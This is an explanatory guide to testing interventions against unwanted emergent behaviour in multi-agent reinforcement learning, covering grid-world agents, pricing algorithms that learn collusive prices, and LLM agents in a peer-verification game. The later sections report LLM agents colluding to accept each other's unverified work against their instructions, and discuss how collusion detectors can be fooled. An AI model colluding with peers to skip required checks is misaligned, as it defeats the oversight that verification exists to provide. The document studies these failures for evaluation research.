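# How to test whether an intervention against unwanted emergent behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning works

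## What is unwanted emergent behaviour, and what counts as an intervention against it?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the agents can settle on joint behaviour that nobody specified or wanted. For example, warehouse robots can block each other at a door, and pricing programs can keep prices high without any communication between their owners. Such behaviour counts as unwanted emergent behaviour when it violates the designer's intention even though each agent, taken alone, meets its own specification. An intervention is a change to rewards, observations, rules, memory or training intended to suppress it.

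### Agents, policies and training runs

In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) built a grid on which two agents collect coins. At each step, an agent moves one cell up, down, left or right and loses 1 point. It gains 50 points for collecting a coin, so a coin four steps away earns it a net 46. Each agent observes its own two coordinates and those of the nearest coin, and its policy is the rule that turns these four numbers into a move. An episode is one play of the game, which ends when the coins are gone or time runs out.

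A learning algorithm produces the policy, rather than a programmer writing it by hand. The algorithm starts with a neural network with random weights, runs many episodes, and adjusts the weights to favour moves that brought more reward. One complete pass through this process is a training run. The random seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator. It determines the initial weights and the exploratory moves, so a new seed gives a new run and sometimes a quite different policy.

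Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to ride on top of a box into the hiders' shelter. The published curves show three training runs, so for judging what this training method tends to produce, the sample size is three, however many episodes each run contains.

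The general form of all these settings is a Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a function that gives each agent its partial view of the state, a probability for each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward for each agent. Agent *i* looks for a policy that maximises its expected discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

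where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Since the next state depends on everyone's actions, the other agents are part of each agent's environment, and that environment shifts whenever they learn.

### Where the gap comes from

When both agents are on the coin grid, the left one is equally far from a coin at the upper left and a coin at the lower right, so considering only its own position, either choice is equally good. But the other agent is nearer to the lower right coin. If the left agent heads there, it arrives too late, then does the same with the next coin, and ends up following the other agent around the grid without collecting anything. Altmann and colleagues had trained the two agents separately, as if they came from different vendors, and each was doing what its training had rewarded.

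Their definition of emergence uses a specification F, a test that returns true if a system's behaviour complies and false if it does not. A system of policies π₁, …, π_N has an emergent property when

F(π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ π_N) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N),

where ⊗ stands for running the policies together and ∧ for "and". In words, the compliance of the whole differs from the conjunction of the compliance of its parts. The inequality also covers pleasant surprises, such as a team that manages what no member could. In the unwanted case every term on the right is true and the left side is false.

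Unwanted emergent behaviour can arise even when the designer's aim is good. On the grid, the global aim is to collect all the coins in as few steps as possible. The agents see only part of the grid and act separately, so the designer replaces the global aim with a local specification for each agent, to reach coins without wasting steps. Together, the local specifications approximate the global aim, but they leave out the fact that only one agent can have each coin. Neither agent's reward or observation includes that fact.

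A learned policy usually meets even its local specification only most of the time. These failures of learning can also spoil the joint result, but they are distinct from unwanted emergent behaviour. For example, an intervention against chasing will not help an agent that never learned to walk to a coin.

The definition helps to locate a fault but is less useful for judging a remedy, because F returns only true or false. A pair of agents that wastes two steps and a pair stuck in a doorway forever both fail, so F cannot show a partial improvement. The definition also evaluates one system at a time, whereas a training method produces a different system from every seed. Finally, it assumes that someone has stated the global aim correctly, which Altmann and colleagues concede may not hold in practice.

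The phrase "taken alone" also needs care, because a system can fail its global aim while each agent meets its local specification, even when interaction isn't the cause. If the designer forgot to penalise bumping into shelves, every agent will bump into them whether or not other agents are present. On a grid, one can check for this by running each agent by itself. The check is useless in a market, because a lone seller is a monopolist and has an incentive to charge the monopoly price.

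### The repeated price game

Much of the evidence on unwanted emergent behaviour comes from a simulated market. In the version of Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, two sellers offer similar products and in every period set their prices simultaneously, each from a list of 15. Customers divide between the two products and buying nothing. With a production cost of 1 per unit, seller 1 sells

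q₁ = e^(4(2−p₁)) / (e^(4(2−p₁)) + e^(4(2−p₂)) + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁.

At the competitive price, neither seller gains by changing its price alone, and at the joint-monopoly price, the sellers' combined profit is highest. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, computes these prices for the same demand as about 1.47 and 1.93. Under the formula, each seller earns 0.22 if both charge 1.47 and 0.34 if both charge 1.93. But a seller that drops to 1.65 while its rival stays at 1.93 earns 0.41 and leaves the rival 0.19. So both sellers earn more when both charge the higher price, but each has a short-run reason to undercut the other.

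The sellers learn by Q-learning. Each keeps a table with one row for every pair of prices from the previous period and one column for every price it could set now, 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells in all. A cell Q(s, a) holds the estimated long-run value of setting price *a* after seeing prices *s*. After each period the seller updates the one cell it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

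Here *s*′ is the new pair of prices, the maximum is taken over the prices *a*′ available next, δ = 0.95 is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which is 0.15 in the setting that Calvano and colleagues study most closely. The seller normally sets the price with the highest value in the current row, but it sometimes tries a random price instead. The probability of a random price shrinks over time, and in the same setting it is 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

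Calvano and colleagues did not instruct the programs to collude and gave them no way to exchange messages. Profits still settled 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level across a wide grid of learning and exploration rates. Calvano and colleagues use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a threat of punishment. A wider definition, which is more useful for comparing markets with other settings, covers any joint behaviour that benefits the agents but works against the purpose of the system.

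Whether behaviour is unwanted depends on whose purpose it is judged against. Each firm may be pleased with its pricing program. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) describes a threat in which neither firm is an adversary, each agent maximises its own firm's profit, and consumers bear the cost. The market violates the specification of a regulator or of the platform on which the sellers meet. An evaluation has to name that party, because it would count a fall in prices as a success, while the firms would count it as a fault.

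### The peer-verification game

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies a different arrangement, in which two agents built on large language models check each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same environment and reproduces its rules.

A game lasts ten episodes. In each episode, both agents use software tools to solve their own task, such as analysing a piece of code, and the environment records every tool call in a raw log. The agents then exchange messages for five rounds, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. They must base this verdict on the other agent's complete log, without omission or summary. Each message is limited to 200 characters, so an agent can send only about 1,000 characters in five rounds, while logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000. The agents therefore cannot send their complete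 logs, and the only verdict that follows the rule is to reject.

The scoring, however, favours acceptance. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. If a peer's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it blindly earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). The base model of Luo and colleagues solves about 87% of its tasks, so accepting would earn about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3. An agent that follows the rule therefore reads in most episodes that its verdict was wrong. After each episode, it writes a private note that stays in its memory. In one game, the note before the first acceptance included the line "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing."

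An episode is collusive when both agents accept without the logs. Luo and colleagues report that Shi, Zhang and Yang found collusion in 93.6% of trajectories (complete ten-episode games) across ten models. A trajectory counts if it contains at least one collusive episode, so the figure measures how often collusion forms, not how much of each game is collusive. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a variant with two message rounds instead of five.

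Unlike in the price game, the models' weights stay the same during play, so all the learning happens through memory, and one trajectory is not a training run. This game also fits the definition of emergence less closely. Each agent is prompted to maximise reward while complying with the verdict rule, so an agent that accepts without the log breaks its instructions. The behaviour is emergent in the sense of Altmann and colleagues only if the reward counts as the agent's specification. That is a fair reading, since the agents learn from the reward, but a reader who takes the prompt as the specification could call the same behaviour plain rule-breaking by two agents at once.

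### Five things one can change

On the coin grid, Altmann and colleagues changed the reward for agents that plan a whole route in advance. Each step in row *y* subtracts 0.55 + 0.05*y* points instead of a flat 1 point. This breaks the tie between the two coins, and the left agent heads for the upper one.

One intervention changed what learning agents observe. It increased the distance used to pick an agent's "nearest coin" when the other agent stood on the path, so a contested coin looked farther away than it was. The effect of such changes is harder to predict in markets. Arslan and colleagues found that keeping the same rival throughout raised prices about as much with the rival's price hidden as it did overall, though they had not planned that breakdown in advance. Hiding the rival's price may therefore not prevent collusion, even though a seller cannot punish a price cut that it cannot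 see. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that sellers who see only their own past price can learn collusion that better survives a change of market.

A platform or regulator usually cannot rewrite the agents, but it can change the rules or the payoffs. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) simulates a marketplace that shows price-cutters to more customers. Consumers can gain, but perhaps only if the platform takes past behaviour into account and treats sellers unequally. Garra changed the payoffs of language-model sellers by subtracting expected damages from the profits of those that overcharged. Under one wording of the prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51, close to the competitive 1.47. With only a warning that someone monitors the market, which changes what the agents read but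 not their payoffs, the average was 1.58. Garra calls these effects exploratory because there were only seven runs per condition.

An intervention can also limit what agents remember. Cahyono deletes the agents' past messages, their private notes or their whole record of earlier episodes. Luo and colleagues report a finding by Shi, Zhang and Yang that a shorter history reduces collusion, but they object that an agent needs memory to be useful over a long task.

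Their own method changes the agents' training but not their memory or in-game feedback. During training, an agent that has received the full log gets a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An agent without the log gets 0 for rejecting the work and −1 for accepting it, whether or not the work was correct. These rewards are used to adjust the agents' weights, while the agents still see the old misleading score in the game.

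Why not simply keep the old score and fine the agents for approving bad work? Luo and colleagues work out what happens. Let a correct verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. Without the log, acceptance is still the better bet whenever

p > (2 + λ) / (4 + λ).

For agents that are right 87% of the time, any penalty λ above about 11 removes the incentive to accept blindly, so λ = 15 is enough. If the same agents improve until they are right 95% of the time, λ must exceed 36, and at 15 they would again gain from blind acceptance. This is a calculation about incentives, not an experiment, but it shows how an honest evaluator could report a success that stops being true once the agents improve.

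The agents' skill is only one of the things that can change. Eschenbaum and colleagues use "context" for settings that stay fixed within one game but differ between games, such as the demand for a product. A new context can stop an intervention from working, just as a new partner or an unlucky seed can. Testing an intervention in one context, on agents that trained together, therefore shows only that it worked under those conditions. What else must a researcher show to claim that it works more generally?

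## What does one complete evaluation look like?

Altmann and colleagues tested their changes on the coin grid and on a second grid, where two rooms share one narrow passage. Their 2024 study uses agents that are tiny by current standards, but it is small enough to follow from the layouts to the final averages. The fault it addresses also occurs in much newer systems. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), a manager agent splits a task among sub-agents, and constraints missing from a sub-task's written description tend to get lost.

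### Two grids and two kinds of agent

The coins on the coin grid lie on a quarter circle, with five in the basic layout. The left agent needs four more steps than the other agent to reach the lower right coin. If the left agent heads there anyway and the chase begins, the game lasts 20 steps, which is the length of the leading agent's route.

On the two-room grid, each agent has to reach a target on the far side of the passage. Both start equally far from the passage and take their shortest paths, so they arrive at the same moment and neither can get through. Chasing wastes one agent's effort, whereas blocking stops both agents from ever reaching their targets.

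Altmann and colleagues ran both grids with two kinds of agent. One is a route planner, which doesn't learn. It turns the grid into a graph in which every move has a weight, then looks for a round trip through all the targets with a low total weight. The search is greedy, meaning it builds the trip piece by piece from low-weight connections instead of comparing all possible trips. The planner uses the whole map but doesn't account for the other agent. If several routes have the same total weight, it picks one at random.

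The other kind is a learner that uses advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method with two neural networks. The actor network gives a probability to each of the four moves, and the critic network estimates the return V that the agent can expect from its current observation. Training compares this estimate with the return G that actually followed a move. The difference,

A = G − V,

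is the advantage of the move. If A is positive, the algorithm makes that move more likely in the same situation, and if A is negative, less likely. In the tests, the learner always takes the move with the highest probability. Two learners on the same layout therefore walk the same routes every time.

In Altmann and colleagues' published code, the tests load the stored networks of separately trained learners in pairs, and neither learns from the encounter. This makes the study a borderline case of multi-agent reinforcement learning, unlike the price game, where each seller keeps adjusting to the other.

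### Four interventions

Each combination of grid and agent has its own intervention. The planner's route depends entirely on the costs of its moves, so both of its interventions change those costs. On the coin grid, the intervention is the gradient described earlier, which makes a step cost 0.60 points in row 1 and 0.80 in row 5.

The two-room grid needed something more elaborate. A step in column *x* and row *y* has the reward

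(5/*y*) · ∛(*x*/4 − 1) − 1.

In column 4 the cube root is zero, so a step carries the usual penalty of 1 point. The penalty is larger to the left of that column and smaller to the right, and dividing by *y* weakens this effect in higher-numbered rows. In row 5, for example, a step loses 1.63 points in column 3 and 0.37 in column 5. In row 1 the formula gives −4.15 and +2.15 for the same columns, so some steps would earn points. The route with the lowest total penalty now goes around the centre of the right room. This detour delays arrival at the passage long enough for the left agent to get into the other room.

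This formula works because its constants happen to produce a useful detour on one floor plan. It doesn't refer to passages or other agents, and a different floor plan would presumably need different constants.

The learner's interventions change its target, which a fixed routine outside the actor network chooses. On the coin grid the routine normally picks the nearest coin. With the intervention, the distance to a coin *t* becomes

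path length to *t* + distance to the other agent, if that agent stands on the path,

and stays at the plain path length otherwise. In the five-coin layout, the other agent stands four steps ahead on the way to the lower right coin. The routine adds 4 to the distance of that coin and sends the left agent to the upper left one. The network's weights stay as they were.

The added distance shrinks as the agents get closer to each other. An agent directly behind another adds only 1 to the distance of the contested coin, so it keeps following if every other coin is more than one step farther away. Altmann and colleagues mention a different weakness, which is that the two paths to a coin may cross only just before the coin, and then the extra distance may come too late to prevent a chase.

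In the two-room grid, one learner must first visit an auxiliary target, such as the cell (1, 1), whenever both agents have equally far to go. The detour adds two steps, so the agents no longer meet in the passage. The learner must have practised walking to this extra cell during training, so the intervention affects training as well as the test.

Both of the learner's interventions require the other agent's position, to lengthen a path or detect a tie, but the learner's original observation leaves it out. On these grids, the simulator can supply the position without extra work. However, Altmann and colleagues wanted interventions for systems in which global information may be unavailable. In a warehouse with robots from several vendors, for example, somebody would have to arrange for the robots to share their positions.

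### The coin test

Altmann and colleagues trained the learner on the five-coin layout with ten random seeds. One run never settled on a working policy, so they left it out. They then generated 20 new layouts by placing between 2 and 12 coins at random on the quarter circle. Each of the nine remaining policies played all 20 layouts with and without the intervention, which makes 9 × 20 × 2 = 360 combinations.

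This design tests the same networks on the same layouts with the intervention (the treated arm) and without it (the untreated arm), so a lucky seed or an easy layout helps both arms equally. It scores each arm by the number of steps the agents take to collect all the coins, which means the same thing in both arms. The planner's reward would not be comparable, because the intervention changes how much each step reduces it.

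On the original five-coin layout, the left treated agent collected the two upper coins and the other treated agent collected the remaining three. Both the planner and the learner showed the unwanted behaviour in 15 of the 20 random layouts. The interventions reduced the number of steps by at least four on average. The planner needed fewer steps than the learner even without the interventions.

The mean saving of 4 steps seems to cover all 20 layouts, including the five outside that group of 15. If the interventions changed nothing in those five, the mean saving in the other 15 would be 4 × 20 / 15 ≈ 5.3 steps. But an intervention can also do harm in a layout that had no problem, for instance by sending an agent to a distant coin when the near one was available. Altmann and colleagues do not report the five layouts separately, so a reader can't tell whether this happened.

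The count of 15 is also less reliable for the planner than for the learner. An untreated planner picks at random between two equally good routes and chases only if it picks the wrong one, so a single game can go well by luck. Measuring how often planners chase on a given layout would require playing that layout many times.

### The two-room test

Without an intervention, the two agents stood at the passage until the game's 30-step limit, and neither reached its target. With the interventions, pairs of learners took 13 steps on average for both to reach their targets, and pairs of planners took 16.8.

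With the intervention, agents that never arrived before now do. This is more informative than the drop from 30 steps to 13, because 30 is the program's step limit and doesn't measure how long the blockage would last. With a limit of 100, the same intervention would have produced a drop of 87 steps.

Altmann and colleagues again started ten training runs for the learners. Only six converged, so the mean of 13 covers only those six. They mention this in a footnote and take it as a sign that the task needs a better training algorithm. They repeatedly saw the same detour in policies from different seeds, which is expected because the floor plan was always the same, the auxiliary target was given, and the learners do not choose their moves at random in the test. The agreement among the six runs shows that a successfully trained learner takes this route, but it is very weak evidence of what the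 learner would do in another building.

For the planners, Altmann and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.06 to 17.54 steps. Intervals computed this way contain the true mean in 95% of repetitions, so their meaning depends on what is repeated. Here the planners' routes to the second target varied slightly because the planner chose at random among equally good routes. The interval describes only the uncertainty from that choice, not from training, since planners do not train, or from the floor plan, which never changed.

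The planners did better on the coin grid, and the learners did better in the two rooms. Altmann and colleagues conclude that the best choice of agent and intervention probably depends on the task. Their caution is justified, because the data can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the intervention. In the two rooms, distorted costs caused the planners' detour, while the learners detoured to an auxiliary target, so the 3.8-step difference may have more to do with the detours than with the agents.

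### What varied and what stayed fixed

| | Coin test | Two-room test |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts in the test | 20, with 2 to 12 coins | 1 |
| What differed between layouts | Number and positions of the coins | Nothing |
| Learner seeds in the result | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Source of chance for learners | Training seed | Training seed |
| Source of chance for planners | Choice among equally cheap routes | Choice among equally cheap routes |
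| Pairs of agents | Two planners or two learners | Two planners or two learners |

The coin test shows that the interventions work beyond the one layout on which the learner trained. The number and positions of the coins changed, so the agents met situations that the designers had not arranged by hand. But every coin still lay on the same quarter circle, so the new layouts shared the geometry that caused the problem and for which Altmann and colleagues had designed the interventions. The test did not cover coins scattered over the whole grid, walls between them, or a third agent. The two-room test used no new layout, so the interventions only had to solve the case that had prompted their design.

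The partner was new to each learner because it had trained alone, but it was always the same kind of agent, trained by the same method. Altmann and colleagues motivate the study with components from different vendors, yet they report no game between a planner and a learner. Such a pair could behave quite differently in the two rooms, where the outcome depends on when each agent reaches the passage.

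### What the study leaves open

Altmann and colleagues describe their environments as relatively simple and call for benchmarks closer to real applications. But a larger environment alone would not answer many of the open questions, because they concern the design of the test.

The study gives no threshold for how much following makes a game count as a chase, and the number of steps also rises when an agent merely walks badly. It is also unclear whether something simpler would work equally well, such as telling one agent to wait a few steps before it sets off, or whether the savings would survive on a grid with a different shape or with a partner from another vendor. Five of the 20 training runs for learners are missing from the results, and it matters a good deal whether they are treated as accidents or as failures of the method. Even without that problem, nine policies on one grid and six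 on the other may be too few to predict how the next one will behave. The coin results are averages over policies, so they don't show whether every policy improved or only most of them.

All the learners had stopped learning before the test. If they kept training together with the intervention in place, they might learn new ways to obstruct each other. Even if they did not, and every other answer was favourable, it would still be unclear how much the owner of a real warehouse could conclude.

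## How is the unwanted behaviour measured?

On the coin grid, Altmann and colleagues counted chases only before the intervention. For the treated agents, they reported only the number of steps. Taking fewer steps saves the robots time, but it doesn't show that the chasing stopped. To claim that an intervention suppresses a behaviour, a researcher has to measure that behaviour with and without the intervention.

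### Outcomes and behaviour

Suppose the leading agent needs 20 steps to collect every coin and spends the last 4 fetching a coin at the upper left. The intervention sends the left agent to that coin first. The left agent picks it up, then turns round and follows the leader until the game ends at step 16. The game is 4 steps shorter, which is about the average saving Altmann and colleagues report, but the left agent has still spent half the game following the leader.

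A direct measure would be fairly easy to build. The program can log each learner's target coin and record every time the other agent takes it first. A game could count as a chase if this happens to the same agent twice in a row. This threshold is arbitrary, so the researcher should fix it before looking at the treated games.

### The collusion index

For the price game, the usual outcome measure is the collusion index, which Eschenbaum and colleagues define as

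M = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit).

It is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a single owner of both products would. With the demand formula given earlier, each seller earns 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the joint-monopoly price. If both charge 1.70, each sells 0.435 units and earns 0.304, so

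M = (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.71.

When one seller undercuts the other, as in the earlier example with prices of 1.65 and 1.93, they earn 0.303 on average and M is 0.70, which is almost the same. Eschenbaum and colleagues also compute M for each seller, which shows the difference. It is 1.67 for the cheaper seller and −0.26 for its rival.

Some studies put prices in the formula instead of profits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) does so in a replication of Calvano and colleagues' market. On its price scale, a common price of 1.70 scores only 0.50. The trained pairs average 0.67, with a mean price of about 1.775. Two sellers who both charge 1.775 score about 0.87 on the profit scale, close to the 85% that the paper quotes from the original study. Comparing 0.67 with 85% would therefore wrongly suggest less collusion.

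An intervention can also distort the index directly. If it fines sellers for high prices, as Garra's did, the fine lowers their profits even when customers pay as much as before. The index should therefore use profits before the fine is deducted.

### High prices without a threat

A high index shows that prices are high, but not that a threat of punishment keeps them high. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, but notes that recent work distinguishes high prices from collusion. The distinction matters because the right intervention depends on why prices are high.

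*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies sellers who can't punish a rival because they don't know one exists. In each round, each of two sellers charges a high or a low price. Each earns β if both charge the high price and γ if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns 0, with 1 > β > γ > 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same temptation to undercut as in the price game but only two prices.

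Each seller runs a bandit algorithm, which keeps the average reward of each of its own actions and uses these averages to choose. Let *s*_H be the share of its high-price rounds in which the rival also charged the high price, and *s*_L the corresponding share for the low price. The two averages are then

V_H = *s*_H β and V_L = *s*_L γ + (1 − *s*_L).

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.4, if the rival matches the seller's price 90% of the time, the seller earns an average of 0.72 from the high price and 0.46 from the low price, so it learns to charge the high price. Douglas and colleagues call this kind of matching "synchronicity". If the rival instead chooses independently and charges each price half the time, the averages are 0.40 and 0.70, so the low price earns more. The averages in the synchronised case are accurate records of what the seller earned, but they don't show what it would earn if it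 changed its price and the rival didn't.

How often the sellers match depends on how they explore. Two identical deterministic algorithms make the same choice in every round, so they only experience β and γ, and Douglas and colleagues prove that they always end up at the high price. If both algorithms keep trying random prices at a constant rate, they never end up there in the long run. If the randomness fades, they sometimes do, depending on chance events in the run. The Q-learners in the price game also explore less over time, but they see past prices, so these results don't apply to them directly.

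Hiding each seller's price from its rival would do nothing here, but having the sellers explore randomly and independently would help. An experimenter can also create the effect by accident by giving two identical agents the same random seed, which makes their random prices coincide.

### The deviation test

To find out whether the threat of punishment sustains high prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut its rival and watched how the rival responded. They reported that the punishment lasted for a limited time and that prices then gradually returned to high levels.

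Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this test on 1,024 trained pairs. They switched off learning, let the prices settle, and then set one seller's price for a single period to whatever would earn it most against the rival's current price. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average. In 98% of pairs, both sellers later returned to their old prices or their old price cycle. The forced cut raised the first seller's profit by 0.035 at once but lowered its discounted later profits by 0.208, and it was unprofitable overall in 92% of pairs.

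The response doesn't always include a gradual return. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), prices dropped quickly and stayed low, often at the competitive level, until they reached certain "restart points" and jumped back. A detector designed to find a gradual return would miss this pattern.

A more basic problem is that a forced price *increase* also sets off a price war, a finding Lopes de Moraes and De Losso credit to Epivent and Lambin. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised one seller's price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51. Calling this punishment is odd, since a seller that raises its price sends customers to its rival.

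The return to high prices can be explained without any threat. Once learning is off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so play must eventually enter a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, all 225 possible price pairs lead to the same cycle, so prices return to it after any disturbance. Even with tables filled with random numbers, prices returned to their old levels in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained tables.

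This explains the return but doesn't rule out punishment, because a rule that punishes can react to any departure from the agreed price, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede. Their calculation of what a cheating seller could earn is stronger evidence. They calculated the most profitable plan against each partner's fixed table, which may involve undercutting repeatedly and anticipating the reaction. On average this plan raised discounted profit by 17.5%, and in all but one pair at least one seller could gain. The gain was still 10.4% in five extra pairs that they trained until the policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done.

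Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Collusion* that algorithms with random exploration learn genuinely collusive strategies. The two sides differ mainly over which deviations a threat must deter. The sellers deter a one-period price cut, but they mostly don't deter the best plan available to a deviating seller. Prices stay high because neither seller ever tries that plan. Seventeen per cent is a lot of profit to leave unclaimed, so "deterrence" seems too strong a word. But the finding comes from one algorithm in one market, and no Q-learner computes such a plan.

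To show that an intervention removed punishment, an evaluator should therefore force price rises as well as cuts, in both arms, and compute the best deviation. The starting prices also matter, because if the intervention has already brought prices down to 1.50, there is hardly any room left to undercut, and a rival's failure to react is weak evidence that punishment is gone.

### Rates per episode, per run and per agent

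The behaviour is easier to define in the peer-verification game. When the logs are too long to send, the two verdicts determine whether an episode is collusive. Luo et al. and Cahyono both follow Shi, Zhang and Yang in measuring this as several rates.

Luo and colleagues report both the run rate, which is the share of games with at least one collusive episode, and the episode rate, which is the share of all episodes that are collusive. They count collusion in a ten-episode game as "converged" if one of the first six episodes is collusive and is followed by at most one non-collusive episode. In one game with the untrained model, both agents colluded in episodes 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, so the game counts as converged even though half of its episodes were clean. Cahyono starts from pairs that already collude and instead uses a "held" rate, the share of runs with at most one non-collusive episode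 after the intervention.

The same ten games with Luo and colleagues' trained model give very different figures depending on what is counted. Both agents accepted without the log in 1 of 100 episodes (1%), and individual agents did so in 11 of 200 verdicts (5.5%). One of the ten games (10%) contained a collusive episode, and 5 of the 20 agents (25%) broke the rule at least once. All four figures are correct, so an author who is careless or has a stake in the result could pick whichever suits the argument.

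Cahyono's data show that the verdict on an intervention can depend heavily on the measure used. In one arm, he replaced one agent in colluding pairs of GPT-6-Luna, a language model, and kept the reward the same. Afterwards, 33% of episodes were collusive, compared with 78% when he replaced nobody. The fall in the held rate from 73% to 3% would on its own suggest a cure, but 80% of the runs still contained collusion.

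When he also stopped the reward, the pairs' episode rate dropped to zero for all three models he tested. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. The newcomer's refusals hid this, so an evaluation that reported only the pairs' rate would have missed that one agent was still breaking the rule.

The share of runs with any collusion also depends on how long the runs are. If each episode had an independent 5% chance of collusion, 23% of five-episode runs and 40% of ten-episode runs would contain at least one case. Real episodes aren't independent, because agents remember earlier ones, but runs in the two arms should still be the same length.

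The best measure depends on the harm. The run rate is the relevant one if a single unchecked approval is enough to release dangerous code. The rate per agent is more useful for deciding which agents to retrain or replace.

### When the detector is wrong

To calculate any of these rates, the researcher must be able to tell whether the evidence arrived. Luo and colleagues check this with a program that removes the spaces from the peer's log, cuts the log into 50-character pieces, and looks for each piece in the messages. If at least 99% of the pieces appear exactly, the log counts as received.

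This check was too strict in games where the channel was wide enough for the log. The trained model appeared to accept work without the log in 33.0% of its verdicts (66 of 200). In 36.4% of these cases, the complete log had arrived, but in an escaped text format, which adds characters around quotation marks and line breaks. In another 27.3%, at least 90% of the log had arrived.

Luo and colleagues then compared only letters and digits, which lowered the trained model's rate from 33.0% to 21.0% and the untrained model's from 47.5% to 35.0%. The estimated effect of training barely changed, from 14.5 percentage points under the strict check to 14.0 under the looser one, because the strict check had wrongly flagged about the same number of verdicts for each model (24 for the trained model and 25 for the untrained one).

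Such luck has a simple general form. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of the true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the innocent ones. If the true rate is *t*, the measured rate is

*m* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*).

If the measure detects the same share *s* of real cases and wrongly flags the same share *f* of other cases in both arms, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, a true drop from 50% to 10% is measured as a drop from 50% to 18%. These errors understate the effect but don't produce one where none exists. They do distort low rates, however. A true rate of 1% would be measured as 10.8%, and nearly all the flagged cases would be false alarms.

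An intervention can distort the comparison by changing the measurement errors. Luo and colleagues used the strict check both to measure the behaviour and in the training reward, so the agents could have learned to paste logs in the approved format without sending them any more often. This doesn't seem to explain the result, because delivery of complete logs rose by 8.5 points under the strict check and by 9.0 under the looser one. Their analysis of the agents' private notes is more vulnerable to this problem. It uses keywords to find notes that relax the rule, and training may have changed the agents' vocabulary along with their reasoning. Reading a random sample of notes from each arm, without knowing which arm they came from, would help to check this.

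A looser check isn't always better. One that ignores symbols cannot distinguish ">" from ">=", which was the bug in one of Cahyono's tasks. Both checks can show that a log arrived, but not that anyone examined it. Luo and colleagues' percentages imply that the trained model accepted work 108 times after receiving a complete log, and that the work was faulty in 7 of those cases.

### What the suppression costs

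An agent can avoid unwanted behaviour by doing the same thing in every situation. An agent that stands still never chases anyone, and a reviewer that rejects everything never colludes. A seller that always charges 1.43, the lowest price on the list, has a collusion index of −0.16, but it would still charge 1.43 if its production cost rose to 1.50, and would lose money on every sale.

The last case is a serious possibility, because a model that rejected all work would get a perfect score if it were measured only in games where the log can't be sent. Luo and colleagues therefore also tested their model in games where the log can be sent. The table compares their results with those of an imaginary reviewer, which is the untrained model with an added rule that makes it reject all work. The figures are percentages from the games where the log can be sent, except for the share of faulty work rejected,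 which covers both kinds of game.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 47.5 | 33.0 | 0 |
| Faulty work rejected | 25.0 | 70.4 | 100 |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Acceptance once the log has arrived | 92.0 | 92.3 | 0 |
| Verdicts that accept correct work with the log | 40.5 | 50.5 | 0 |

The imaginary reviewer does at least as well as the trained model in the first three rows, and only the last two rows show that it is useless as a reviewer. Task success, the most obvious measure of an intervention's downsides, doesn't reveal this because an agent can solve its own tasks while refusing to approve anyone else's.

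Measuring task success is still necessary because it can reveal a different kind of damage. Luo and colleagues trained a variant that received rewards for its reviewing but not for its own work. After four updates, it colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 43.3% for the untrained model, but it solved only 80.8% of its own tasks, compared with 85.8%. Their full method changed task success by −0.5 points over both kinds of game, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.2 to +4.0, so the data are compatible with no loss or with one about as large as the variant's. It is up to whoever uses the agents to decide, preferably before the results are in, whether a loss of five points would be acceptable.

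## What should the treated system be compared with?

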